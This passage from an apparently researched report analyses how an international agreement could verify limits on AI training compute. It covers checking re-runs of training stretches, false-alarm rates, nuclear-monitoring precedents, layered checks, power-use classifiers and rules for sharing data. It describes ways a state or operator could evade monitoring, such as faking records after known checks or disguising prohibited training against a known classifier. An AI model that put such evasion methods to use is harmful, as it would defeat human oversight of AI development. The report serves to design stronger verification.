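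If training is only approximately reproducible, the verifier has to re-run short stretches. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that numerical errors were small but grew with the length of the stretch. Starting each stretch from a committed checkpoint prevents differences from building up over the whole run.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such checks give the wrong result. The team trained three kinds of small neural network and re-ran ten random stretches of 50 steps from each run, alongside a statistical test. The system rejected no honest runs for two of the networks and 4.4% for the third, an image classifier. When the trainer had invented 10% of a run, the system accepted it 31% to 47% of the time, depending on the network. The sampling formula gives a 35% chance that ten checks would miss every invented stretch, and about a 5% chance that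 29 checks would.

The image classifier's results were not exactly reproducible, so the verifier had to tolerate larger differences. Nguyen and colleagues expressed each difference as a share of the distance the weights should have moved during the stretch. The verifier set the tolerance from a single reference run, and it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one case, the trainer had computed only 35 of the 50 steps, but the stretch passed because the difference was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65. The networks had at most about 500,000 parameters, and the researchers did not test forgers who designed their records to defeat the check. These error rates therefore cannot be applied to a large run by a determined state.

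The procedure has two other weaknesses. If the verifier reveals its choices during training and the trainer knows there will be only ten, the trainer can safely invent all the records after the tenth. A trainer could also submit records from one run and the finished model from another, unless the verifier confirms that each stretch begins where the previous one ended.

The parties could also argue over how large a difference to allow after seeing a result. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) avoids this by fixing both the measure of difference and the threshold when the operator makes its commitment. Neither an accused operator nor its accuser can then loosen or tighten the standard to suit the result.

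### The attribution problem

Even with a fixed threshold, the verifier cannot tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. The operator may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or the checking software may have made a mistake. Cankaya calls this the *attribution problem*. The checks deter much less if the operator can plausibly dismiss anomalies as malfunctions, but if the verifier treats every bug as a deliberate violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement.

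Cankaya's design is meant for a *covert adversary*, a state that will cheat only if it expects to escape detection. It is deterred when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the gain from cheating. With a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be only slightly larger than the gain. But if other governments accept malfunction as the explanation for nine out of ten mismatches, the effective chance of being caught falls to 9.5%, and the loss has to be more than ten times the gain.

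Critics point out that a cheat could keep its violations within the normal range of error and wait until frequent false alarms led the verifier to ignore anomalies. They are particularly worried about the AI agents that Cankaya would use to judge whether a workload served a prohibited purpose. Such judgements depend on context and would probably produce many more false alarms than comparing two numbers, as would any check of training that relied on a loose tolerance.

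Cankaya proposes that the parties test the system in advance to learn what typically causes false alarms. They would also agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures, ending in a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating. Cankaya leaves open what an investigation would involve, partly because that is a political question.

For inference, the rounding itself could help investigators find the cause, because it depends on the hardware and software that produced the result. The table gives examples.

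| Possible cause | What the verifier could try | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator declared the wrong software version | Re-run with other versions | One version gives an exact match |
| The operator hid extra requests in a batch | Re-run with larger batches | A larger batch gives an exact match |
| A chip had a brief fault | Re-run other records from the same chip | All the others match |
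| The operator invented the record | Ask for intermediate results and repeat the tests above | Nothing gives a match |

The last case is the hardest to prove, because an unknown fault could also leave the verifier without a match.

Random hardware faults are unlikely to explain more than an occasional mismatch. Baker and colleagues cite a 2011 study that found at most one memory error per billion hours of a device's operation and a 2015 study that found at most 30. At the higher rate, 100,000 devices would have about one error every two weeks, and a verifier who checked a tiny fraction of the records would almost never select the affected one. These studies predate today's AI chips and cover only memory errors, so the parties would need to measure current equipment. A software bug is a more plausible cause of repeated mismatches, because it can affect every record produced by the same program.

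The parties could also agree on how many faults to tolerate, as Cankaya suggests. Suppose they allow three unexplained mismatches per audit of 3,000 checks. An operator that falsified 0.1% of its records and had no genuine faults would exceed the allowance in only about 35% of audits, but would have a 99% chance of exceeding it at least once in ten audits. An honest operator that averaged one fault per audit would have a 17% chance of doing the same. Exceeding the allowance is therefore a good reason to investigate but weak proof of cheating.

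Baker and colleagues propose starting such an investigation with a request for clarification. If that failed, the verifier could concentrate on the suspicious site or activity, for instance by checking a larger sample. A sample of 30,000 records would contain about 30 false ones if the operator had falsified 0.1% of all records, and probably none if a single fault had caused the original mismatch. Next, the automated checks could disclose more than whether a record passed. The operator's own employees could then inspect the declared work, and finally the verifier might read the operator's code.

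Each step makes it easier to find the cause but exposes more of the operator's secrets. An honest company might refuse to show its training code to a rival government, even if the code would clear it. The parties would therefore have to decide in advance how much an operator must disclose and what the verifier may conclude from a refusal.

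## Rules for error rates, calibration and disclosure in compute monitoring

In most of the nuclear disputes, governments had not agreed beforehand how strong the evidence had to be or who could examine it. Negotiators of an AI training agreement could settle these rules before the first alarm, while neither side knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused. The table compares the outcomes of the earlier cases.

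| Case | Measurement | Error rates agreed beforehand? | Who had the data | Who judged | Did others accept the finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test yields, 1976–1990 | Seismic magnitude | No | Many countries had recordings; Washington kept its formula secret | US government | No; Washington softened the charge in 1990 |
| Double flash, 1979 | Light | No | US government and its advisers | White House panel | Still disputed |
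| North Korean plutonium, 1992–1993 | Isotopes in samples | No | IAEA | IAEA Board | Most of the Board did; North Korea did not |
| Shortfalls at Tokai, 1994–2003 | Plutonium balance | Yes, as planning guidelines | IAEA and Japan | IAEA | The IAEA made no accusation |
| Kara Sea tremor, 1997 | Seismic waves | No | Anyone using open stations | CIA, after an outside review | Broadly, that it was not a nuclear test |
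| Suspected North Korean test, 2010 | Isotopes, seismic waves | No | CTBTO members, researchers | No official body | Still disputed |
| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2011 | Uranium particles | No | IAEA | IAEA Board | Assad's government did not; later evidence supported it |
| Tremor near Lop Nor, 2020 | Seismic waves at one station | No | Some recordings are public; US intelligence is not | US government | China did not; experts disagree |
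| Iranian particles, 2025 | Uranium particles | No | IAEA | IAEA Board | Iran, Russia and China did not |

Only the accounting at Tokai had agreed error rates. Those rates showed how little an annual balance could rule out, though they did not decide the outcome. In the other cases, the accuser could decide how much certainty to require after seeing the evidence.

Open data helped most when further recordings could answer the question, as they could for the 1997 tremor but not the 2010 one. Cooperation from the accused state helped more, as in the 1988 joint experiment and the later inspections in Syria.

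### Where the comparison with computing fails

Unlike earthquakes, jobs on a chip all have operators who could have kept records of them, so an innocent operator should usually be able to explain an alarm. But the operator also controls the background activity from which monitors must distinguish a violation. A company can choose legitimate software that looks like training and hide prohibited training among it, whereas China cannot make the earthquakes around its Lop Nor test site look more like explosions.

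Calibration also goes out of date much faster in compute monitoring than in nuclear test monitoring. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk transmits P waves as it did in 1974, and the half-life of xenon-133 never changes, but chip makers release new designs every year or two, and operators update their software far more often.

Compute-monitoring data may contain commercial and military secrets, whereas a seismic recording reveals little that a government needs to hide apart from the explosion. Daley warns that even summary data on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing base is, especially when analysts combine the data with satellite images, hiring and publications. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only technical feasibility but accepts that legal and commercial obstacles may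 matter sooner than technical ones.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the more basic objection that trained experts can check nuclear verification measurements against objective standards but have no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from an AI system in advance. This is a serious problem for any agreement that limits model capabilities. It matters less for a limit on computation, because power use and data traffic are physical quantities. Even physical measurements can be disputed, though, as the years of argument over the yields of Soviet nuclear tests showed.

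### A different tolerance at each step

When clarification and closer inspection do not resolve ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues suggest two stronger responses. In extreme cases the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips, and governments could impose partial penalties before the evidence was conclusive. Baker and colleagues do not give an error rate for any step in the process.

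In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues treat the required level of certainty as a political choice and point out that no past agreement has been perfectly verifiable. Politicians would still need to know what a given error rate meant in practice.

The table gives an invented example with 1,000 compliant sites. A classifier classifies each site once a day, and each later check applies only to the cases that failed the one before.

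| Step | What counts as failing | Innocent cases that fail | Number a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | The classifier reports prohibited training | 1% of daily judgements | 3,650 |
| Query | The operator's explanation does not account for the flag | 5% of flags | 183 |
| Managed inspection | Re-run records do not match | 2% of inspections | 3.7 |
| Formal finding | A separate team using another method confirms the violation | 2% of the remaining cases | 0.07 |

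An average site would receive three or four unnecessary queries a year. Inspectors would make an unnecessary visit about every two days, and governments would wrongly find a violation about once every 14 years. A 1% error rate would be intolerable for a formal finding but acceptable for a query that takes an operator an hour to answer.

Each extra step also gives a real violator another chance to escape. If every check caught 95% of the violations that reached it, only 81% of violations would end in a formal finding. Governments could miss fewer violations by keeping a case open after an inconclusive inspection and watching the site more closely.

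Partial penalties are harder to justify. Baker and colleagues suggest them to deter a state from building up a large violation out of many small, ambiguous ones. But honest operators also accumulate ambiguous results. If false flags occurred independently in the example, about 33 of the 1,000 honest sites would receive eight or more flags in a year. Penalties based on the number of flags would therefore punish some honest operators for bad luck, so they should count only flags that a more reliable check has failed to clear.

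Switching off chips during an investigation is expensive if the suspicion is wrong. At $2 per chip per hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in a separate calculation, idling 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day. But waiting for a full investigation could give a violator time to finish training and copy the model.

Harack and colleagues describe a possible workaround. Equipment at the data centre would encrypt a finished model with two keys, one from the operator and one from the verifier. The operator could not use the model elsewhere until the verifier released its key, so investigators would have more time and the chips could keep running. The method depends on secure encryption equipment and cannot stop data from leaking through a hidden channel. It would also give the verifier great power over an honest company's most valuable product, so an agreement would need a deadline by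 which the verifier either released the key or opened a formal case.

### When several checks make the same mistake

The low rate of false findings in the example depends on the checks going wrong for different reasons. Suppose one false flag in 1,000 comes from a legitimate program that fails every check. The classifier mistakes it for training, and the operator's explanation relies on a faulty log. The re-run fails because the verifier's software mishandles a new chip, and the separate team unknowingly used some of the same code.

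About 3.7 innocent cases a year would then end in a formal finding, roughly 50 times as many as before. To keep false findings to one in ten years, such shared faults would have to account for fewer than one in 135,000 false flags. The cases would probably also cluster in time, because many sites might install the same program at once. Governments could see no false findings for years and then dozens in a month, which they might mistake for a coordinated violation.

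Harack and colleagues make a similar calculation for missed violations. If a violator has a 20% chance of evading one mechanism and a 5% chance of evading another, it has a 1% chance of evading both, provided the two are independent. This assumes that an alarm from either mechanism is enough to expose the violator. Acting on an alarm from either one reduces missed violations but produces more false alarms, as the next table shows for two independent checks that each detect 95% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of innocent cases.

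| Rule | Violations detected | Innocent cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either check can raise the alarm | 99.75% | 2% |
| Both checks must agree | 90% | 0.01% |

An agreement could let either check prompt a query but require both to support a formal finding.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that they call "largely independent". Three use technology: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

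The technical layers are not fully independent, because network taps and power sensors would probably both send their data to a trusted computing cluster for analysis, and faulty software there could corrupt the results from both. The same fault would not affect human sources. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, and a detailed account from one of them could be strong evidence if inspectors could confirm it. Silence from the staff would prove much less, because a government can choose loyal people and restrict what each of them knows. Harack and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes to help in open settings such as academic research but not in secret government projects.

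A safety margin can also create the same error everywhere. Verifiers could use power measurements to estimate how much computation a site could have done, then compare the estimate with the declared work. To prevent operators from hiding spare capacity, verifiers might assume that the chips worked very efficiently. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an honest operator might then be unable to account for all the estimated computation. If the verifier assumes that chips reach 50% of their theoretical speed and an honest operator achieves 40%, a fifth of the estimated computation will appear to be missing every day, and further measurements will not remove the error.

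Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the efficiency operators can achieve in practice and helping them reach it. The dispute over Soviet yields showed that any extra caution should go in the decision threshold, where the other side can see it.

### A coarse alarm or a record of the work

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give coarse signals such as power use. Some think a coarse detector is good enough if an alarm only leads to a question. Seismology is used this way under the test ban. Power sensors would also reveal less about a company's work than detailed records would.

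Others, including the UN Scientific Advisory Board, doubt that such signals can show what a chip was doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected classification from power use to be difficult if a well-resourced state tried to evade it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of their work, published in March 2026, describes checked logs of chip activity as potentially strong evidence that no illegal training took place.

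The classifiers developed in 2026 make a coarse trigger more plausible than it was when Scher and Thiergart wrote. A false-alarm rate of 1% to 3% is manageable if operators can quickly produce records that clear them, but it is far too high to support an accusation. Collecting more readings from the same detector may only repeat its errors. The evidence therefore supports using coarse detectors to select cases for investigation, then deciding those cases from workload records.

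Triggers can miss violations, so inspectors would also need to audit some sites that had raised no alarm. If they chose 5% of sites at random each month, any given site would have a 46% chance of at least one audit within a year.

Verifiers cannot check workload records that the operator has lost or destroyed. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that verifiers could also presume it indicated a substantive one. Presuming a substantive violation is riskier because honest operators lose data through hardware faults and mistakes. Negotiators could base the response on the amount of computation left unexplained. A one-day gap in the records for 100 chips leaves 100 chip-days unexplained, far too little for a large training run. A month-long gap for 10,000 chips leaves 300,000 chip-days unexplained, about ten times what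 Shavit's figures imply for training Google's PaLM.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss a method that would leave inspectors less to infer. Inspectors would divide chips into small groups, perhaps 128 each, with fast connections inside each group and a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to and from users but would be too slow for the updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. For a model with 70 billion weights stored at two bytes each, a full set of updates is 140 gigabytes. A connection limited to one megabyte a second could carry about 250,000 four-byte tokens a second, but would take 39 hours to send those updates once.

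Checking the speed of a connection is much simpler than deciding whether a power reading looks like training. But developers are finding ways to train with less communication between sites, so a limit on connection speed might need frequent revision. Operators would also be unable to use the restricted chips for large training runs that the agreement permitted.

### Testing instruments and the people who use them

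The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for testing analysts before a dispute begins. At least two laboratories designated by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must analyse any samples that inspectors send away. To qualify, laboratories take proficiency tests on samples without knowing what the organisers have added. They have 15 days to report the relevant chemicals and need at least two A grades and a B in three consecutive tests.

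A laboratory fails the test if it reports a relevant chemical that was not there, however many others it identified correctly. The scoring therefore penalizes a false accusation more heavily than a single missed chemical. Designated laboratories have to keep taking the tests to stay designated. Laboratories in the United States, Russia and China have all qualified, so a government that distrusts one result can compare it with another from a laboratory that met the same standard.

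An AI agreement could include similar tests for monitoring teams. Independent organisers would give each team unlabelled recordings of permitted work, permitted training and disguised prohibited training. The recordings should include legitimate jobs that earlier classifiers got wrong, such as processing long prompts. Teams that performed well would qualify to analyse evidence in real cases.

Such tests could exclude incompetent teams but would contain far too few cases to certify the very low error rates needed for formal findings. Chemical analysis is also easier in one respect, because a nerve agent's structure does not change from year to year.

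Tests on recordings would not reveal a badly installed sensor or a damaged cable, so the parties would also need joint trials at working data centres. As in the 1988 nuclear experiment, each government could host the other's specialists while both measured the same known event. Scher and Thiergart suggest temporary access to an operator's code would help, because verifiers could match readings from that data centre to jobs they had identified. But an operator that chose all the sample jobs could leave out the ones most like a planned violation, so the visiting team would need to run some jobs of its own and keep the details secret until the test.

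A plan under discussion would create a public archive for this kind of research. Publicly funded computing centres would publish readings from their chips' built-in counters, with labels showing whether each chip was training a model, running one or doing something else. The archive could start in Switzerland, for example. The country's Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, and researchers used it to develop Apertus, a language model whose weights and training data are public.

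The archive could fill an important gap, because Rahman and Tajdari's data came from small groups of chips running relatively few distinct programs. If a classifier made no mistakes on 1,000 distinct and representative programs, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate for a new program would fall from about 5% to 0.3%. But the contributors would be volunteers with little reason to hide anything, so their data would be much less useful for measuring how well a classifier detects disguised training. Commercial services might also behave differently from academic ones.

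A state planning to cheat could use a public archive to practise evading detection. Harack and colleagues recommend developing verification equipment and software openly while keeping some test content private, so that nobody can prepare for the exact test. The parties could use the public archive to improve their classifiers and a secret collection to measure error rates.

They would have to repeat the measurements for each manufacturer's chips and each new generation. Major software updates may also require new tests. Until a new chip passed its tests, an agreement could allow its readings to prompt a query but not to support a formal finding. Operators might then delay testing to keep their newest chips exempt, so inspectors would have to audit untested chips more often.

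Daley also wants joint testing to begin before negotiating positions harden, and points out that the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades preparing the test-ban network. AI verification would need short cycles of testing and revision. The computation limit would also need regular review, because better algorithms could allow a run below the limit to produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent.

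### Who should see the data

The test ban treaty gives every member state access to the raw recordings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, applies a narrower version of this rule to AI. A technical body would pass all the information it received or generated, including monitoring data and inspection results, to the United States and China, which would each run their own verification effort.

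Equal access makes it harder for one government to base an accusation on data that the other has never seen. It also lets both check the technical body's work for mistakes. But raw data from AI chips could reveal far more than raw data from seismometers, and a recipient could store it for years and reanalyse it with better tools.

Daley argues that an AI agreement needs *filterability*, meaning that monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to verify what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed. In Daley's view, a promise that inspectors will ignore the secrets they see is not enough. Daley cites a demonstration of limited disclosure in six narrow verification tasks but accepts that nobody knows whether the approach would work against a determined state.

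Without such protection, Daley expects the two sides to enter a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts access, which makes its rival less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can make the problem worse, because tools that extract more evidence of compliance from the same data can also extract more secrets.

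If other governments receive only a filtered result, they cannot repeat the analysis and have to trust whoever designed the filter. Disputes over Soviet yields involved some of the same difficulty, because outsiders could study the seismic recordings but not the official formula. Equal access works well for seismic data, but rival states would be unlikely to accept it for detailed records of AI training.

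A possible compromise is to disclose more as the evidence becomes more serious. Both governments would routinely receive the outcomes of checks and hashes of the underlying recordings, while the recordings stayed sealed at the site. After a failed query, a joint team could open the relevant recordings and use the hashes to check whether anyone had altered them. Before a formal finding, specialists from both countries would examine the same evidence. Other members would receive the specialists' conclusions, including any disagreements and the range of uncertainty. Daley proposes a similar role for a panel of cleared or jointly trusted experts when sensitive methods cannot be made public.

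Harack and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement for the most sensitive material. Human assessors would work inside a neutral data centre that both sides monitored, and could send out only a single bit, yes or no, for each judgement. Microsoft and Huawei already give governments a related form of limited access by letting officials examine source code in controlled facilities. Assessors of AI systems might face much tighter restrictions, including a ban of several years on working for governments or major AI companies, because they would remember what they had seen.

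A one-bit answer protects secrets well but doesn't show how confident the assessor is. An assessor who was 55% sure of a violation and one who was 99.9% sure might both answer yes. Three bits could distinguish eight levels of confidence, and would add little risk for the operator if assessors made only a few judgements.

The risk grows with the number of checks. A verifier that received one yes-or-no answer for each of 3,000 checks a day would collect about 137 kilobytes in a year, and Baker and colleagues warn that even kilobytes of output might reveal an algorithm. Routine answers would reveal much less, because nearly all would report a match. But a verifier that could design its own checks might use each one to ask about something secret. The operator should therefore be able to review the checks in advance, and the agreement should limit the total information that leaves the site.

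### Should classifiers and thresholds be public?

A government can challenge an alarm more effectively if it knows how the classifier works and where the threshold lies. Harack and colleagues argue that openness also lets outside researchers find faults and verifiers pay rewards for reporting them. But a violator can also study a public classifier, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier performed worst against a disguise designed with knowledge of its internal workings.

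Keeping the classifier secret would offer little protection against the governments that matter most. China and the United States would each be unlikely to let the other's software monitor its data centres without inspecting it, and inspection would give each the information it needed to disguise its computing activity. Negotiators should therefore measure the classifier's detection rate against opponents who know it well, and rely only on that rate.

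The parties could publish the method, the measured error rates and the rules for setting thresholds, but share the exact software only among themselves. Any change to a threshold should apply only to later readings. Otherwise, an accuser could lower the threshold after seeing a suspicious result, or an accused state could demand an increase just large enough to avoid being flagged.

### How an accused operator could answer

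An operator accused by mistake could defend itself by running the same program again, which is impossible when an earthquake is mistaken for a nuclear test. If the operator says that a legitimate job caused the alarm, inspectors can watch that job run on the same chips and check whether the classifier flags it again. A match would greatly weaken the accusation, because legitimate work would then be almost as likely as training to produce the reading.

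The operator should have to commit to the program's code and inputs before the alarm, as in the hash-based designs. Otherwise, it could later write an innocent program that reproduces the suspicious signal. Inspectors would also need to check that the program did useful work and had run at the time in question. The demonstration would fail if the operator had replaced the chips or updated the software, so sites would have to preserve old versions of both for an agreed period.

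The operator should also be able to ask a different qualified team to analyse a sealed duplicate of the recording. The second analysis is most useful if that team uses its own software, since otherwise it may repeat the first team's error. If the teams disagree, their report should give both results rather than only an average.

Even with these tests, someone would have to decide how to treat a mismatch, because it could have an innocent technical cause that nobody can identify, as in Cankaya's attribution problem. The published proposals give limited guidance on who should decide. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement outside the scope of their report. *How to Catch a GPU* does not specify the response once a verifier detects a violation, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control have found permanent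 consultative commissions useful for resolving ambiguous cases, but a commission with equal numbers of members from two rival governments could easily deadlock.

Separating the technical question from the political one would help. Qualified experts could report their methods' error rates and how likely the evidence would be under each explanation. The two governments, or a wider council, would then decide whether the agreement had been broken and how to respond. A government that rejected the technical report would at least have to identify the measurement or assumption it disputed.

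### Where talks between the United States and China stand

In late 2026 the United States and China are discussing AI risks but have announced no limit on training and no system for verifying one. After a September summit, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both sides, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

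When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

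The incident channel could eventually carry queries that follow an automatic flag, but the announcements create no duty to answer them. Under the test ban treaty, a state would have 48 hours to reply. Governments could start testing detectors before any such duty exists. Daley suggests starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises, in which laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists would measure what candidate systems detect, what they leak and how quickly they give a warning.
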